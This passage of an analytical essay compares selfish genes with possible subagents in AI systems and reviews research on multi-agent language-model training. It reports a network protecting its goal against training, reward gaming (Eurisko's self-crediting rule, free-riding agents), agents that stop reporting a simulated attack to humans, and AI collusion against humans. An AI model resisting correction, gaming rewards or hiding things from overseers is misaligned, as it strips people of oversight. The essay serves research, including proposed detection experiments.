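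A reader's reply to Kulveit's essay uses a simple game to test when a group has an intention of its own. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A choice counts as intentional if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. A player who expects an opponent to foresee and exploit any definite choice does best to toss the coin, so both players can toss intentionally. But the pair cannot intend the two tosses, because a random mixture of results is never better than the best result in it, and so no preferences over the four possible results make two tosses the pair's single best option. If both players choose heads, the pair's choice can be intentional too.

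### What would make an agreement binding?

Ngo acknowledges that the main gap in his account is that it is unclear what would hold subagents to their agreements without outside enforcement. A later version of an agent may find that an earlier version made a burdensome promise out of ignorance. The earlier version was usually not intelligent enough to predict whether the later one would keep the promise, so it could not base the bargain on that prediction.

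His tentative answer is that many agents might settle on keeping their past selves' commitments, because a habit of self-trust benefits all their successive selves. An agent that breaks those commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

This resembles reciprocity, except that the repayment comes from someone else. The past self is gone and can neither reward nor punish. Suppose that keeping an inherited commitment costs c, that having one's own commitments kept is worth b, and that δ is the probability that a later self will exist and know what this one did. If each self honours its predecessor's commitments only when the predecessor behaved well, keeping them pays when

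δb ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least one third. The arrangement fails if the agent knows which self will be the last. That self gains nothing by keeping its commitments, so the self before it has no reason to keep its own, and so on back to the first. The arrangement also fails for a commitment so mistaken that c exceeds b. Ngo's best reply is that a more capable self can often satisfy old wishes with little effort, which lowers c.

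The biological cases give little support to this answer, since none of them clearly shows reciprocity. They do suggest another answer to Ngo's question, which is that enforcement can come from inside the group. The genes that suppress a meiotic driver are in the same genome as the driver and gain by suppressing it. A coalition of goals could be stable in the same way if most subagents lost when one of them broke an agreement, and if some of them could stop it.

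In later work, Ngo looks for decision procedures that each subagent does best by following. A familiar example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter does best by cutting evenly, since the chooser will take any larger piece. Fair meiosis has a similar effect on genes, but meiotic drivers gain by corrupting the procedure, so a coalition of subagents would also need a way to protect its procedures.

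### Meiotic drive and resistance to training

Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, has compared selfish genes and cells with parts of an AI system that training fails to correct. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Elmore distinguishes two ways this might go wrong, and calls the comparison speculative.

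A network as a whole may learn a goal and behave during training in a way that protects that goal. Elmore compares this to cancer, whose cells evade the body's controls. Alternatively, part of a network may persist simply because training fails to change it, perhaps because changing it would temporarily worsen the network's performance. She compares this to meiotic drive, and expects it to be more common where something shields part of a network from updates.

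Elmore regards recombination as the main way genomes keep their genes aligned, because a gene whose future partners are unpredictable does best by helping to build a good organism. She sees no direct counterpart to recombination in gradient descent.

Dropout, a technique for training neural networks, has a historical connection with genetic recombination. It temporarily removes randomly chosen units at each training step. When Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2014, they cited a theory by Adi Livnat and colleagues that sex favours genes that work well with many different others. Dropout similarly discourages units from relying on particular others. If every unit has a 50 per cent chance of removal and one unit is useful only alongside four specific others, those four will all be present in one step out of 16 on average.

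However, dropout was designed to stop networks from fitting accidental features of their training data, not to control selfish units, and a removed unit comes back at a later step with its weights intact. Dropout therefore copies the shuffling of partners but not the competition to be passed on. One reader of Elmore's essay suggested that dropout might disrupt a group of units that together resisted training, but it could also favour groups with built-in backups.

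### Does part of a network have anything to gain?

Gradient descent changes each weight w by

−η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and η sets the size of the step. The same L applies to every weight. A part of the network that makes L larger does not leave fewer copies of itself. Training adjusts it until it does less harm.

In this respect the parts of a network share an outcome even more completely than the genes of an asexual organism do. But they do not share a fate in the biological sense, because they leave no descendants. Relatedness does not apply either, because a single network contains no population whose members reproduce. Meiotic drive has no direct equivalent, because there are no gametes that a part could enter more often than its rivals.

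Elmore's second comparison now rests only on persistence. A part that already does a job leaves few errors for a rival part to correct, so it may last even if the rival would eventually have done the job better. This could produce something like the early influence that Ngo describes. But a part that persists because the network needs it is more like an essential gene than a selfish one.

Programs whose parts do have separate scores behave differently. In 1983 Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated each one by how valuable its discoveries were. One rule got a very high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of things that other rules had found. This is much closer to meiotic drive, because the rating belonged to the rule, and the rule could raise it without improving the program or understanding what it was doing.

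Ngo's assumptions concern goals that reason about their situation, so the arithmetic of gradient descent does not refute them. But it makes the third assumption doubtful during training, because the loss is an outside incentive that acts on every part of the system. The assumption is more plausible for a system that keeps memories or chooses its own training data after its developers have stopped correcting it.

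### Handing goals to other agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, draws an analogy between conflict within organisms and conflict within AI systems that delegate work. He notes that gut bacteria help us digest food but can multiply out of control after antibiotics kill their competitors. He also cites conflict between parts of a genome, and two US government agencies that ran opposing campaigns, one promoting cheese and the other discouraging saturated fat. An AI given a goal might similarly pass parts of it to other AIs that act to preserve themselves or gain influence. Hendrycks concludes that giving the first AI the right goal does not guarantee that the whole system will pursue it.

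Splitting a goal among subagents can also distort it even when none of them is selfish, because the pieces may not add up to the original. That part of his argument doesn't depend on biology, but the part about self-interested subagents applies only if they have something separate to gain, as gut bacteria do when they multiply. A copy of a model that runs for ten minutes and then stops leaves nothing behind unless its work affects later training or which models people keep using. An agent with a lasting memory, its own budget or a developer competing for customers is more like the bacteria.

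### Teams trained on a shared reward

Researchers now train teams of language models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to reward. They can reward every agent for the team's result or try to reward each for its own contribution. When the reward is shared, an agent can contribute almost nothing and still get equal credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this free riding as a recurring failure. More specific rewards can fail too. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for running tasks in parallel may start other agents that do no useful work.

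Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a lazy agent in a system where one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. The two agents have the same weights but different instructions, and both receive the reward for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the next message changed.

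Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Afterwards the second agent had much less, and often just copied or summarized the plan. The pair's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. Instructions against trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent but did not restore the second agent's influence.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a solution by its number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn solution gets a weight of 1/2, while each turn in a correct four-turn solution gets 1/4. Training therefore favours short exchanges, and an agent that adds nothing tends to shorten them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. A version that also rewarded influential steps, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, reached 78.4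 per cent.

The lazy agent has the same weights and the same reward as its partner, so it gains nothing at the partner's expense and is not a cheater in the biological sense. Shared reward does not favour idleness that harms the team, but it is a weak signal of who helped, because an idle agent gets full credit whenever the others succeed. The remedy is to measure contributions better, which is a different problem from resolving conflicting interests.

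In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained larger teams in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. All the agents share one set of weights and receive the same credit for the team's result. The researchers compare the weights to a gene pool, but the team is more like a clone, because its agents differ only in their instructions and what they have seen, much as liver and nerve cells differ while carrying the same genes.

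Shared credit was enough to train a useful team. On a set of difficult proof problems, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent as a team with up to eight specialists and 23.8 per cent as a single agent. Across the wider set of tests, a single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage, so most of the gain came from extra computation. The agents offered each other help more often as training went on, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

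The researchers also tested the agents in games they had not been trained on. In one, each agent could keep its tokens or contribute them to a common pool. Average contributions were 81 per cent at step 100 of training, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and recovered to just over 50 per cent by step 200. When the game also let agents punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

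Identical weights were therefore not enough for cooperation once the game gave each agent a separate payoff. One agent's winnings did nothing to pass on the weights it shared with the others, whereas a genetic relative's success helps pass on shared genes. Zarov and colleagues compare successive stages of training on a shared reward, so their results do not show whether individual rewards would have produced more or less cooperation. They mention a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which language models trained together collaborated better than models trained separately. That is evidence for joint training, but to isolate the effect of sharing a reward, researchers would need to train the same team twice and change only how the reward is divided.

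Agents that cooperate within a team also may not cooperate with people outside it. In a simulated cyberattack, the agents kept refusing to take part, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the attack to the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent at step 50 of training to zero by the end. In another scenario, which involved a falsified safety report, the rate of reporting to humans fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this.

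### When helping has a private cost

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents separate stakes and varied them. Each of two agents has a task with a hidden danger that only the other can look up. An agent can earn 0.35 by doing its own work, or it can give this up and pay a fee, k, to find the danger and warn its partner. In the controlled version, the partner follows a script so that a lookup always brings the team a success worth 1 in total. If the agent's share of this is α, looking up the danger pays when

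α > 0.35 + k.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the agent's share of the reward in place of relatedness. At k = 0.10, the threshold is 0.45, so an agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by helping, although the pair gains 0.55.

Some models followed this calculation closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always helped when helping would raise it by 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. But Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where it stood to lose, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent. Both described the payoffs correctly when asked, and some of their explanations put the partner's safety ahead of their own loss.

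A separate stake can therefore change what an AI agent does without making it selfish. In this experiment, Malenfant told the models their payoffs but did not train them on those payoffs. Models that help at a loss might stop if training repeatedly rewarded them for their private share.

### Bargains that genes cannot make

A serious objection to the comparison is that genes cannot plan ahead. Natural selection cannot favour a gene for accepting a loss now on the promise of later repayment. Subagents that reason could make such a promise, keep records of it and agree in advance on a penalty for breaking it. Reciprocity may therefore be rare inside organisms mainly because of the limits of genes, rather than because of anything true of coalitions in general.

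Programs might also be able to make commitments in ways that people can't. Tim Freeman proposed that two programs could jointly build a successor, check its code together and then give it their resources. Ngo replies that this works only if the successor's goals are written explicitly in its code. Nobody can yet read a neural network's goals reliably from its weights, and a subagent could also misrepresent what it wants to get better terms.

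The ability to reason would help subagents evade control as well as cooperate. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, observe that the parts of a collective tend to become simpler as it turns into an individual. The specialized castes of social insects, for example, have smaller brains. They say this is partly because simple parts are easier to control, although intelligent ones may be more useful. Human societies are an exception, since their members stay intelligent and move between groups, while institutions such as reputation, punishment and payment influence what they do.

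If subagents can reason, human institutions may be a better guide than genomes. Hendrycks proposes that AIs form a group to stop any member from exploiting the rest. This resembles the parliament of genes, but Hendrycks notes that it fails if one member is stronger than all the others combined. The members could also collude against humans. The possibility that subagents can reason is a good argument against ruling out reciprocity among them. But a subagent that can profit from breaking a bargain still needs a reason to keep it, however well it reasons.

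### How to look for separate stakes in a trained model

Inconsistent behaviour is weak evidence of subagents with conflicting interests. A model that is cautious in one conversation and reckless in another may just have learned different responses to different situations. Specialized parts do not establish such a conflict either, since the liver and heart have different functions without having opposed interests.

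*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences, and treats agents as probability distributions that could combine into a coherent whole. Such a model could make the idea precise, but it would not settle whether a system contains subagents with interests of their own. A researcher can often divide the same behaviour into components in several ways, and a component that is useful for description may have nothing to gain.

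An experiment like Malenfant's inside a single model would provide better evidence. Researchers would first have to identify a part of the model that influences behaviour in many situations. They would then hold the model's overall reward fixed and vary only how much influence that part would have after further training. If the model's behaviour repeatedly shifted in ways that preserved the part's influence, even when this lowered the overall reward, the part would have something like a stake of its own. The effect should disappear when researchers disable that part, but not when they disable an unrelated part of similar size. Otherwise, the conflict might be between the trainers and the whole model, which would be protecting its goals, rather than among the model's parts.

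Researchers could also look for conflict hidden by suppression, as biologists do when they cross flies and expose masked meiotic drivers. Disabling one part of a network might allow another to take over decisions at the expense of the model's overall performance. Damage alone can make a network behave oddly, however, so the takeover would be evidence of conflict only if it followed a pattern that researchers had predicted. They should also try the method on a model with two parts they have deliberately trained on different rewards. If the method misses the conflict there, finding none in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that none exists.
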